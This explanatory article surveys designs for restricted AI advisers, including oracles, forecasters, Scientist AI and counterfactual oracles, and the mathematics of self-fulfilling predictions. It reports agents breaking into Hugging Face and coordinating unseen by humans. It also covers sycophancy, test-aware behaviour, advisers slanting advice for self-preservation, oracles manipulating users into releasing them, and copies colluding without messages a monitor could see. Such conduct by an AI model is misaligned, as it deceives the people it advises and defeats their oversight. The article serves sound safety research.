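# Restricted AI strategic advisers: forecasters, oracles, goal-free predictors and small distilled models

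## What does a strategic adviser do, and why restrict one?

A strategic adviser is an AI system that a government, laboratory or other body consults about a large decision with uncertain consequences. General-purpose language models are the obvious candidates, but developers increasingly train them to be agentic, meaning that they choose outputs to bring about some outcome. A non-agentic system only reports or predicts. Because an agentic adviser could slant its advice towards its own goals, several researchers have proposed more restricted advisers. A forecaster would only give probabilities for stated future events, and an oracle would only answer questions. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, would explain and predict without any goals of its own. Developers could also use distillation, training a small model to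 reproduce a larger model's outputs for a limited kind of analysis.

Governments already use AI for simpler work than strategic advice. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a 2024 UK Cabinet Office report in which 37% of government departments were actively using AI and a similar share were piloting or planning it. It also mentions Redbox, a tool that streamlines ministers' workflows. Several separate jobs lie between speeding up a minister's paperwork and telling the minister what to do.

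### From describing to recommending

A government may have to decide whether to require outside approval before any company starts one of the largest AI training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues for acting early because hardware spreads, algorithms improve, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model could make restraint impossible, perhaps without anybody noticing at the time. Yet the evidence for any particular rule is thin. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities advance fast while knowledge about harms and effective safeguards arrives late and incomplete. A government that requires approval now must act on little evidence, but if it waits, the requirement may no longer restrain anyone.

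An adviser could start by describing which companies plan training runs above a given size, what testing they already do, and how other countries treat them. It could forecast, for example by estimating the probability that a developer will move its training abroad within a year of the rule. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives a question of the same type, whether a given policy will decrease carbon emissions. The adviser could also propose options, such as requiring approval before training, requiring approval before release, or only keeping a register of large runs. Proposing options gives it a good deal of power, because a minister cannot choose an option that never reached the list, even though this looks like the most harmless of these jobs.

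The adviser then compares the options. In *Design Sketches*, Forethought, a research organisation, describes a tool for this called "deep briefing", which gives anyone facing a decision a quick summary of the main considerations and tradeoffs, with more detail wherever they want it. Recommending an option also requires a value judgement, such as how many months of delay to useful products a given cut in the risk of catastrophe is worth, and facts alone do not supply one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal article, uses the term "values laundering" for cases where an AI system resolves such a tradeoff without people and the apparent neutrality of the result hides the choice of values. It concludes that on the most important questions, AI should clarify what decision people are making and let them make it.

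The border is less clear than that advice suggests. Whoever compares options has to choose the criteria, and the article warns that AI could manipulate a deliberation through framing. It also concedes that people would need to oversee AI decisions less if the systems were aligned with the public good, but a ministry cannot yet check whether they are.

### Who wants AI advisers

Ben Goldhaber expresses the boldest hopes for AI advisers in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. He worries about an intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that might follow once AI systems can design and build more capable ones. He imagines people turning to AI advisers that deserve trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and that share enough of those methods for people and systems to trust one another's reasoning. He thinks these advisers would counsel against an intelligence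 explosion if, and only if, it were dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate around the advice. In one scenario, everybody has a truthful adviser and knows that everybody else has one, so a supermajority of the public discovers that it holds a common view. In the other, every government consults such advisers, understands the moves open to its rivals, and learns which hardware and institutions would make an agreement verifiable.

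The weakest step in the argument is the one from knowledge to coordination. Game theorists distinguish a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do, from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. Accurate, shared advice can solve a stag hunt, because the players need only assurance that the others will cooperate. It does little to solve a prisoner's dilemma until somebody changes the payoffs, for example with inspections and penalties. The situation Goldhaber describes fits a stag hunt, but in a follow-up post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he fears that rival models with different tolerances for risk would turn it into a prisoner's dilemma. The licensing decision depends heavily on which game applies, because other countries might willingly copy the rule in a stag hunt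 but take advantage of it in a prisoner's dilemma.

Goldhaber does not claim that good advisers would recommend a halt, and he says an adviser built to argue for one would lose the trust that made it useful. He also admits that he takes good answers for granted, although validating them might prove too hard. A reader's reply to the follow-up supports this doubt, arguing that AI systems need far more training data than people do, so they advance faster in mathematics and coding, where feedback is plentiful, than in philosophy and long-range strategy, where it is scarce. If good strategic advice requires a large gain in general capability, it may arrive at the same time as the danger Goldhaber wants it to prevent.

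In *6 potential misconceptions about ai intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen, who has spent several years making decision-analysis tools, argues for software that does the work of respected public intellectuals and top forecasters. He says those people rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, and he sees little reason why software could not do the same. He imagines a system about twice as effective as the best human intellectuals and safer to take advice from, which people would consult about whether to build anything stronger. He grants that a system a hundred times better might not be safe, especially if it arrived quickly. One commenter replied that strategic ability could be the last thing an AI system needs before it can take over the world, and suggested aiming for something more passive. Gooen also warns that forecasting organisations have struggled to produce estimates that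 matter to a decision, and that decision-makers often ignore the ones that do, which is a problem for every design.

Chris Leong's series *Wise AI Wednesdays* concerns AI advisers that give wise advice and leave the agency to humans, rather than acting directly in the world. He hopes for a "wisdom explosion" in place of an intelligence explosion, though he admits in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* that the notion is rather vague. In *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, he prefers to train advisers by imitation. The laboratory would fine-tune a separate copy of a base model for each adviser on demonstrations by people it considers wise, and avoid reinforcement learning (training by reward and trial) if possible. This leaves the laboratory to decide who counts as wise. And if a minister follows the adviser every time, the adviser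 is in effect making the decisions.

### Four ways to fail the user

Suppose the adviser tells the government that licensing is unnecessary, and the advice is bad. The simplest explanation is that the system misjudged how fast capabilities would grow, or had too little information about enforcement, and nobody gained from the mistake.

Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, to the stage of training that rewards a model for replies that human raters approve of. Raters often score text that tells them what they want to hear above text that is true. If a minister reveals that she dislikes a rule, a sycophantic adviser will give her persuasive reasons to dislike it. Goldhaber argues that advisers should act as fiduciaries, as a doctor serves a patient's health even when the patient would prefer something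 else.

The adviser might also be pursuing goals of its own and choosing its advice to advance them. Its advice on licensing could be especially unreliable because the rule directly affects future AI systems, and the bias could run either way. A system that behaved as if it wanted fewer limits on AI would argue against the rule, while one that behaved as if it wanted to stay in service might argue for it, because the next training run produces its replacement. David Mannheim, quoted by Goldhaber, has pointed out this second incentive. Manipulation means influencing someone's decision by means that bypass or exploit their judgment, and a system can do that using only true but carefully selected statements.

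Last, the developer may control what the adviser will say. Goldhaber expects AI companies to face an incentive to train away whatever concerns their models might express about AI development. In the licensing case, the companies that build the most capable advisers would also have to apply for approval. A nonprofit developer such as Bengio's LawZero has a position too. In *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة*, a newspaper column published in Arabic, Bengio raises the possibility of laws against training misaligned models until their developers have shown them to be safe, so he has already come close to answering the ministry's question. LawZero's funders also include possible clients. Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. None of this shows that a LawZero system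 would give slanted advice, but a ministry ought to know it before asking.

A careful user can separate some of these causes. Asking the question twice, once as a supporter of the rule and once as an opponent, should expose flattery. Comparing advisers from rival companies should expose one developer's slant, but not an interest the whole industry shares, such as its interest in licensing. An adviser's past forecasts give some measure of its error. An adviser's goals are the hardest to detect. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of Bengio's essay, reports that some advanced models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

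### What the agents did in the summer of 2026

Until this year the worry about goals rested largely on theory and laboratory experiments. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 that joined the attack. In his column, Bengio stresses that none of the 1,200 alerted a human engineer, although they knew that the conduct broke their safety instructions. He attributes the episode to training, whereas many observers treated it as a security failure and called for stronger sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run agents. In his explanation, models first learn to imitate text by people who had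 goals, and then reinforcement learning adjusts them towards whatever earned reward, including goals that nobody specified. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to reach those goals. When Bengio writes that models "seek" or "try", he means their observable behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness. He traces flattery, cheating and self-preservation to this same training, and TuttoTech reports his conclusion that fixing them one at a time is a game of whack-a-mole. He names Scientist AI among the alternatives.

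These incidents are only partly relevant to advisers. The agents had tools and a competition to win, and an adviser without network access cannot break into a company. Bengio also offers his causal account as a set of hypotheses, and he leads the organisation that is building the alternative. But the models a ministry would consult have been through much the same training as the agents. Persuasion is also a concern, because it is the main way an adviser can have any effect. Bengio told AFP, in the article The Times of Israel published, that AI agents may learn to persuade people to act in ways that suit the agents, and his column cites a study in which conversational systems persuaded more reliably than human experts.

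### Taking agency apart

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system: a scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that fits that preference. A chess engine prefers winning to losing, but a classifier that learns only to assign high probability to what it observes has no such preference. Doubling the weight on one class would give it one. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what a system knows.

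The proposal starts from the idea that removing any one of intelligence, goals or affordances greatly reduces the risk. A highly intelligent system with strong goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Scientist AI keeps intelligence high and limits the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the formal paper on the design, relies on a related distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that chooses its predictions to influence events. The other designs fit the same scheme, although not all of their inventors thought in these terms.

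| Design | Permitted output | Component it reduces | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Probabilities for stated events | Affordances | Writing the questions, and every job except forecasting |
| Oracle | Answers to questions | Affordances | Choosing the questions and acting on the answers |
| Scientist AI | Probabilities and explanations | Goal-directedness, and affordances in part | Supplying the values and deciding |
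| Small distilled model | Analysis within a limited field | Intelligence, in part | Whatever falls outside that field |

These reductions differ in how easily an outsider can confirm them. An inspector can read the scaffold, the ordinary code that controls a model's inputs and outputs, and see that it releases only a number or a paragraph. Nobody can currently inspect a neural network in the same way to check that it has no goal. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves note that a pure text predictor easily acquires goals through later training or the scaffold.

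Every adviser needs some affordances, or ways to affect the world, because advice that reaches nobody is useless. If a minister signs a licensing order because of a paragraph an oracle wrote, the paragraph has affected the world, and an oracle with goals would have had a reason to word it to serve them.

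## Can an oracle be kept from choosing answers that change the world?

An oracle can be confined by running it on a sealed computer and letting out only its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, analysed several methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, this is partly because people can still walk into traps, fall for social engineering (tricks that get somebody to hand over access), or come to depend on the oracle.

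*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents a small formal model of the problem. It assumes that the confinement works perfectly and that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises a reward. At least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead its users to release it, and release earns the highest possible reward. Such an oracle always gives an answer that gets it released. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe against this oracle should also be safe against a weaker one.

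An oracle can also change the world without tricking anybody, and even without giving a false answer.

### Forecasts that come true because somebody announced them

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcome they describe. In their example, a bank estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a forecast of disease spread that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong.

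Long before machine learning, social scientists debated whether a public prediction can stay correct once people react to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) reviews the debate. Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public prediction of social events was impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a correct public prediction can exist. Their core argument can be shown with a single probability that changes when it is announced. If the announced probability is 0, the resulting probability can't be lower, and if it is 1, the resulting probability can't be higher. So if the resulting probability changes without jumps as the announced one rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point. That value is called a self-consistent answer, or fixed point, because it is still correct after everybody has heard it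 and acted on it.

More than one forecast may turn out to be accurate once it is announced. In Heitzig's example, a startup founder asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, the company attracts little money or effort, and 0.1 turns out to be correct. If it announces 0.9, the company attracts enough of both to make 0.9 correct. An announcement of 0.8 would also be correct, but only precariously. Nothing in the founder's question favours one of these numbers over the others, so when the oracle picks which accurate number to report, it in effect decides whether the company will probably succeed or probably fail.

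Rewarding the oracle for accuracy does not settle whether the company fails or succeeds. Suppose the developer uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. A self-consistent answer p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for 0.8 but 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. The score therefore rules out the precarious answer, 0.8, but does not favor either 0.1 or 0.9 over the other.

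In practice, an accident of training might determine which forecast the oracle gives. Perdomo and colleagues study the common routine of deploying a model, collecting the new outcomes and retraining the model on them. They prove that this routine converges on a model that further retraining leaves unchanged, as long as the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) is smooth and strongly convex and the world does not react too strongly to the model. They call such a model performatively stable. The founder's case has more than one stable forecast, so the first forecast determines which one retraining reaches. With the reaction curve Heitzig gives for the story, a first forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually 0.1, whereas a first forecast of 0.85 climbs to 0.9.

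The oracle's track record would not reveal any of this either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes and whose predictions no efficient test could distinguish from the true outcomes. A ministry that checks an adviser's past forecasts will catch ordinary errors, but an adviser whose forecasts caused the outcomes they predicted would pass.

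### When the score rewards a predictable world

An oracle can also score better with an incorrect answer than with a correct one. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the performatively stable model from the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest expected error after the world has reacted to it. They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If μ is the coin's own lean away from one half and ε is how strongly the forecast moves the coin's bias, the stable forecast leans by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal forecast leans by μ/(1 − 2ε).

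With a μ of 0.1 and an ε of 0.2, the stable forecast is a 62.5% chance of heads, and the coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, although the coin would then land heads only 63.3% of the time. Overstating the chance lowers the expected squared error because it moves the true probability further from one half, which makes the coin easier to predict. The error falls only from 0.2344 to 0.2333, but optimisation works by accumulating small improvements like this.

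Stronger feedback makes the distortion much larger. Suppose the ministry considering a licensing rule asks how likely a certain developer is to move its training abroad within a year. If nobody hears an answer, the probability is 0.3. Announcing a probability p changes it to 0.2 + 0.6p, because investors and foreign governments read the forecast and prepare for the move. The only forecast that stays correct once announced is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected squared error of announcing p is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is highest (0.25) when p is 0.5 and lowest (0.2) when p is 0 or 1. The correct forecast therefore scores worst, and an oracle that maximised its score would announce either that the developer will certainly stay or that it will certainly leave. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows more generally that, under some conditions, methods that look for stable forecasts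 converge on the forecast with the greatest error after the world reacts.

These incentives matter only if training passes them on to the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether it does. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A system that recommends articles, for example, can change its users' tastes or drive some of them away. Most learning algorithms rely on the assumption that they have no such influence. The researchers found that changing the learning algorithm, such as by adding meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system learns, can reveal a hidden incentive to exploit this shift. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the users. In small "unit tests" for the problem,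 meta-learning and Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, both sometimes failed, but both passed once the researchers applied their mitigation.

These were toy environments and the failures were occasional, but they happened without anyone specifying the goal of changing the users. A developer who compares several versions of an oracle over months of live use and keeps the one that forecasts best is running a similar outer process, and may select a version whose forecasts make the world easier to forecast.

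### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle cuts the link between the reward and the influence of the answer. A user asks about some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. With a small probability the system then triggers an erasure. It hides the answer from everybody, an automatic judge waits until the true value of F emerges, and the oracle receives a score. In all other cases the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards shows the answer to the user. The reward is

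R = I × S(F, o),

where I equals 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there was not. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule.

The oracle no longer gains from an answer that persuades users to release it, because its reward is zero whenever a user sees the answer. When the oracle is rewarded, nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody sees the report, which is 0.3 for the ministry's question. This argument assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic judge.

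Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a very small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. After a public forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned anyway plus 60% of what the network had predicted. For example, a company that would have earned 6 and was predicted to earn 6 earned 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate for this company. The network learned only from the erased episodes, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published forecasts. Its forecasts would mislead a bank that needs to know how much a company will earn, but they would still show an investor which company will do best, because publishing them raises every profit by the same 30%.

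The design requires many questions for training, because the oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. At an erasure rate of 1%, a developer who needs 10,000 scored answers must collect a million questions. At 10%, a hundred thousand are enough, but users go without one in ten of the answers they asked for. A question about the coming year also yields no feedback for a year. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow one erasure to cover many questions, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores. Each erasure then produces more feedback, but all those answers are withheld together. A developer could also do most of the training on past events, which no answer can change, and use erasures only for later corrections.

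Users also have to ask questions whose right answers the automatic judge can work out after an erasure. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is erased. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page lists a later contest in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the "planning world", the model of events that the system uses to compute its answer. The system works out what would happen if nobody read the answer, then shows the answer every time. This means nobody ever observes a real case in which an answer went unread, so the forecast for that case is only as good as the system's model of it.

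#### Asking twice, and asking copies

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the ministry to ask again after an answer is erased. If the ministry would put the same question to another oracle and read the reply, the first oracle's best forecast describes a world influenced by that reply. In the licensing example, an oracle that expects its replacement to announce 0.3 should itself answer 0.38. The ministry therefore has to go without an answer until the year is over, and so does anyone else whose own inquiry could affect the outcome.

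Widespread use breaks the design even if no user asks twice. Suppose a hundred banks, newspapers and ministries ask copies of the same oracle about the developer's plans, and the system decides separately for each copy whether to erase its answer. When one answer is erased, about ninety-nine others remain and influence the outcome the judge uses to score the erased copy. If each copy forecasts that outcome as well as it can, they all end up announcing about 0.5, the self-consistent answer the design was supposed to avoid.

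Cooperation between the copies would be worse. Identical systems tend to give the same answer to the same question. A copy that takes this into account compares only policies that all the copies would follow together, which game theorists call superrationality. The best shared policy is the one with the lowest squared error after the world has reacted, so every copy announces 0, or every copy announces 1. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated by posting messages, which a monitor can look for, but these copies would not need to exchange any. LessWrong lists a later post by Armstrong on the subject, with the subtitle "break superrationality, with superrationality".

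The system could instead make one erasure decision for all the copies. That restores the answer of 0.3, because nobody has heard a forecast in the cases that earn a reward. But an erasure then leaves every user without an answer at the same time. For a question that takes a year to settle, the developer would also have to hold back every later answer that might affect the outcome, including answers to different questions. This gets harder as more people use the oracle.

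### Answers too short to do harm

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets users read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of permitted ones. At the extreme, the list contains only yes and no, and neither is likely to get the oracle released. To allow more general answers, a designer could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. To ask which of n companies' shares will do best over the next week, the designer makes the companies the permitted answers and gives a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1) for naming the company that finishes in place r, which ranges from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst.

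An oracle's choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one. A probability to the nearest percent has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits. Ten such probabilities carry about 67 bits, enough to distinguish about 10²⁰ messages or to encode eight characters of ordinary computer text at eight bits each. A 500-word briefing runs to roughly 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. If the concern is that an oracle will persuade someone to do something, a probability is a far safer output than a paragraph.

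Limiting the number of bits in an answer does not limit its consequences, though, since a single bit is enough to choose between the founder's 0.1 and 0.9. The low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded after people have read its answer and reacted to it, so all the incentives of performative prediction remain. If it were asked about the developer's plans and scored by squared error, it would pick 0% or 100%, both of which are on the list.

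Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise the problem and recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives any answer. Their own example of fictional companies shows how easily a question fails this test. Suppose the oracle names one company and publishes an accurate forecast of what it would otherwise have earned, and only that company's profit changes as a result. A company that would have earned 20 then earns 26, which beats the 25 earned by the company that would otherwise have come first. Any of the six companies that would have earned between 20 and 25 becomes the best performer if the oracle names it. To know in advance whether a question passes the test, the user has to know how people would react to each possible answer, which is much of what the oracle was meant to provide.

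Some questions, such as which of several research projects to fund, have no obvious right answer even in hindsight. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle recommends and one picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to the difference in their results. This works where someone can try two options side by side, which a country cannot do when deciding whether to adopt a licensing rule.

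#### How short answers add up

Answers that are safe on their own can combine into a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an episodic reward, under which the oracle maximises only the reward for its next answer, not for a series. They also consider a user who believes that any message of up to five bits is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit reply. The user might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If the user cannot check either half until both have arrived, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message, and both receive the reward when the user reads it.

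Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question, which is very slow for a strategic adviser. Ten forecasts about events a year away would take ten years if asked in sequence. Asking for all ten at once takes one year but gives the oracles 67 bits to share. Governments usually need many linked forecasts together, so they would be under constant pressure to ask for them all at once.

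An episodic reward also doesn't guarantee that an oracle will ignore later episodes. An outer process that selects oracles by their performance over many episodes can bring back the incentive to influence later ones, and Krueger and colleagues' experiments with meta-learning make that a realistic concern. A short list of allowed answers at least stays short whatever the oracle has learned, and an inspector can read it.

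### Reporting a range so that there is nothing to choose

Heitzig objects to all counterfactual questions. They assume that nobody will read the answer, and the ministry knows when it asks that this will be false. If the outcome depends on what the ministry comes to believe, the answer does not describe the actual world. In the licensing example, the counterfactual oracle gives a probability of 0.3, and announcing that figure raises the probability to 0.38.

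The objection is strong if the ministry wants to know what will happen and weaker if it wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the opposite case for questions about future risks, where a good prediction is one that people prevent from coming true. A minister who is told that an epidemic would kill 50,000 people without the forecast knows what her measures must prevent. The self-consistent forecast already includes the effect of her measures, so if it is low, she might conclude that she does not need them. The better question depends on her purpose, and she has to know which one the oracle answered.

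Heitzig wants to take away the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers by having it report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. He does not want to stop answers from influencing people, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced. Requiring only that the probability after the announcement lie somewhere in the set is not enough. The founder's {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them, and the useless answer "anything from 0 to 1" always meets it.

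He therefore imposes a stricter condition. Write f(C) for the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. The set must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where C′ stands for any part of C, including the empty set, which represents no answer at all. A reader may narrow the set down and act as though the narrower version had been the answer, and the resulting probability will still be in the set. The set also contains no value that such a reading could not produce. Among all sets that satisfy the condition, the oracle must report the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about order-preserving functions, guarantees that a smallest one exists. The rule settles the answer in advance, so the oracle has nothing left to select.

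If the answer must be a single interval, the calculation is simple under three conditions: a higher announcement never lowers the resulting probability, that probability changes without jumps as the announced number changes, and announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the individual numbers in it. The calculation starts with the probability when nobody hears an announcement, which is 0.3 in the licensing example. Announcing 0.3 would make it 0.38, announcing 0.38 would make it 0.428, and the next steps give 0.457 and 0.474, approaching 0.5. The oracle reports 0.3 to 0.5 because that interval covers the whole sequence.

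| Rule for answering | Announced probability | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Self-consistent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest squared error after the reaction | 0 or 1 | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| Heitzig's interval | 0.3 to 0.5 | Between 0.38 and 0.5 |

The interval starts at 0.3, although the probability is at least 0.38 once anybody reacts to the announcement. Lower values describe a world in which nobody heard it, which Heitzig calls the wrong world. He includes them because the reader may disregard the answer, so the interval is correct but wider than an attentive reader needs. If the ministry would pay the developer to stay whenever the probability of leaving exceeded 0.4, an interval of 0.3 to 0.5 would not settle the decision. For safety checks on an AI system's outputs, Heitzig suggests comparing the upper end of the interval with the threshold, and a cautious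 ministry could do the same.

#### Where choice can return

The rule determines the answer only once it is known how people would react to every possible announcement, and Heitzig takes that reaction as given. In a real system, a neural network would have to estimate it. He proposes that ordinary code outside the network search for the interval. Training would then grade the network only on the accuracy of its estimates. The proposal suits Scientist AI's scaffold, although that design's predictor avoids fixed points by treating its released answers as interventions.

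But an outcome can only test the estimate for the announcement that the oracle actually made. Heitzig lists the estimates for all other announcements as an open question. These estimates can strongly affect the interval. If the network estimated the reaction as 0.2 + 0.7p instead of 0.2 + 0.6p, the upper end of the interval would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. A network that tends to favour one outcome could skew the estimates that nobody can check, and the search would then produce a biased interval.

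The designer must also choose the rule that determines which answers the oracle gives. Heitzig worked through a version of the founder's story in which silence leaves her chances at 0.4 and ambiguous answers unsettle her. The smallest set contained the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated points above them, but not 0.8 or 0.9. His even-handed variant, which must include every self-consistent answer, gave 0.10 to 0.90. The founder would learn from the wide answer that success could sustain itself, which the narrow one leaves out, but she would learn little else. Heitzig argues that leaving out the optimistic answers is right, because someone who starts from 0.4 and keeps asking would never reach them. He calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision. Designers at least make that decision in advance, and others can inspect it.

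A small difference at the starting point can also have a large effect. Suppose the conditions for the simple interval hold and 0.8 is the border between chances that fall and chances that rise. A founder whose chances without an answer are 0.79 then hears "0.1 to 0.79", and one whose chances are 0.81 hears "0.81 to 0.9". No oracle is likely to estimate chances precisely enough to tell these two founders apart.

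Repeated questions move the interval towards the self-fulfilling end. Suppose the ministry and everybody else react to "0.3 to 0.5" as they would to its midpoint, 0.4, which makes the probability 0.44. If the ministry asks again, the probability would stay at 0.44 if the oracle said nothing, so the new interval is 0.44 to 0.5. After another round it is about 0.48 to 0.5. Each answer is correct when the oracle gives it, but successive answers move the probability towards the self-consistent answer of 0.5. The rule removes the oracle's discretion over a single answer, but the ministry steers the outcome by continuing to ask, probably without noticing.

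Linked questions need a joint answer, since each announcement can affect the other outcomes. Heitzig extends his mathematics to this case and shows how to approximate the answer in a finite number of steps, but the computation required grows explosively. Under his worst-case bound, guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 on ten linked probabilities requires checking about 6 × 10²⁷ directions. A faster method might exist for well-behaved cases. Without one, developers would have to treat linked questions separately, and copies of the same network could then skew their unchecked estimates the same way, just as copies of a counterfactual oracle could. Heitzig supports the proposal with proofs and worked examples, but nobody has yet reported training a system to use it.

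## How accurate are AI systems that only forecast?

Unlike Heitzig's oracle, AI forecasters already exist in large numbers, and they compete publicly against each other and against people. These contests mostly avoid the problem of an oracle's prediction changing the outcome. For example, a bot's forecast doesn't change how many cars Tesla delivers in a quarter.

### From a question to a probability

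Most of these forecasters are general-purpose language models inside a scaffold that leads them through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking one, built by the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes the system had launched three subagents, extra model instances that each do part of the work, and had read 16 websites. Three minutes later it returned 7%. Its explanation was that halving the rate would require treatments against more than 200 viruses, approval and mass production before 2040, and regular use by people who consider a cold a minor nuisance. A probability falls quickly when several things must all go right. For example, four independent steps with an even chance each will all succeed only about 6% of the time.

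The instructions to the model can be short. Metaculus, a platform that scores people's forecasts on public questions, gives its own test bots the question, the exact criteria for settling it and a summary of recent news. It asks the bots to state how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes, before they give a probability. It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

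The same model often gives different numbers when it answers the same question again, so developers usually combine several attempts. If five runs put the chance that a parliament passes a bill this year at 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.6, the median is 0.3 and the 0.6 has little effect. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that 86% of the winners in a fall 2025 tournament combined forecasts in some way. It recommends three to seven runs on models from different companies, since their mistakes overlap less. Adding weak forecasters makes the combined forecast worse. In spring 2026, the best single bot finished 4.51 points behind a team of professional human forecasters, and combinations of the two to ten best bots finished about 2 points behind. A combination of all 173 bots did clearly worse than those smaller combinations.

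The last step is recalibration. The developer compares the system's old forecasts with what happened and fits a correction. In the common version, Platt scaling, the correction replaces a probability p with p′, where

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b.

If the old forecasts stayed too close to 50%, the fitted a will exceed 1. For example, with a = 1.3 and b = 0, 0.3 becomes 0.25 and 0.8 becomes 0.86. Platt scaling improved the average Brier score of Metaculus's bots on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Some developers also forbid extreme answers, because one misreading at 99% confidence can outweigh the gains from many correct forecasts.

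AI forecasts are much cheaper than human ones. The 15 best bots in the fall tournament spent about $1.40 per question, while a forecast from human superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds no proof that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised statistical models. It cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasters left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. A ministry that wants to predict next year's unemployment rate may therefore do better with ordinary statistics.

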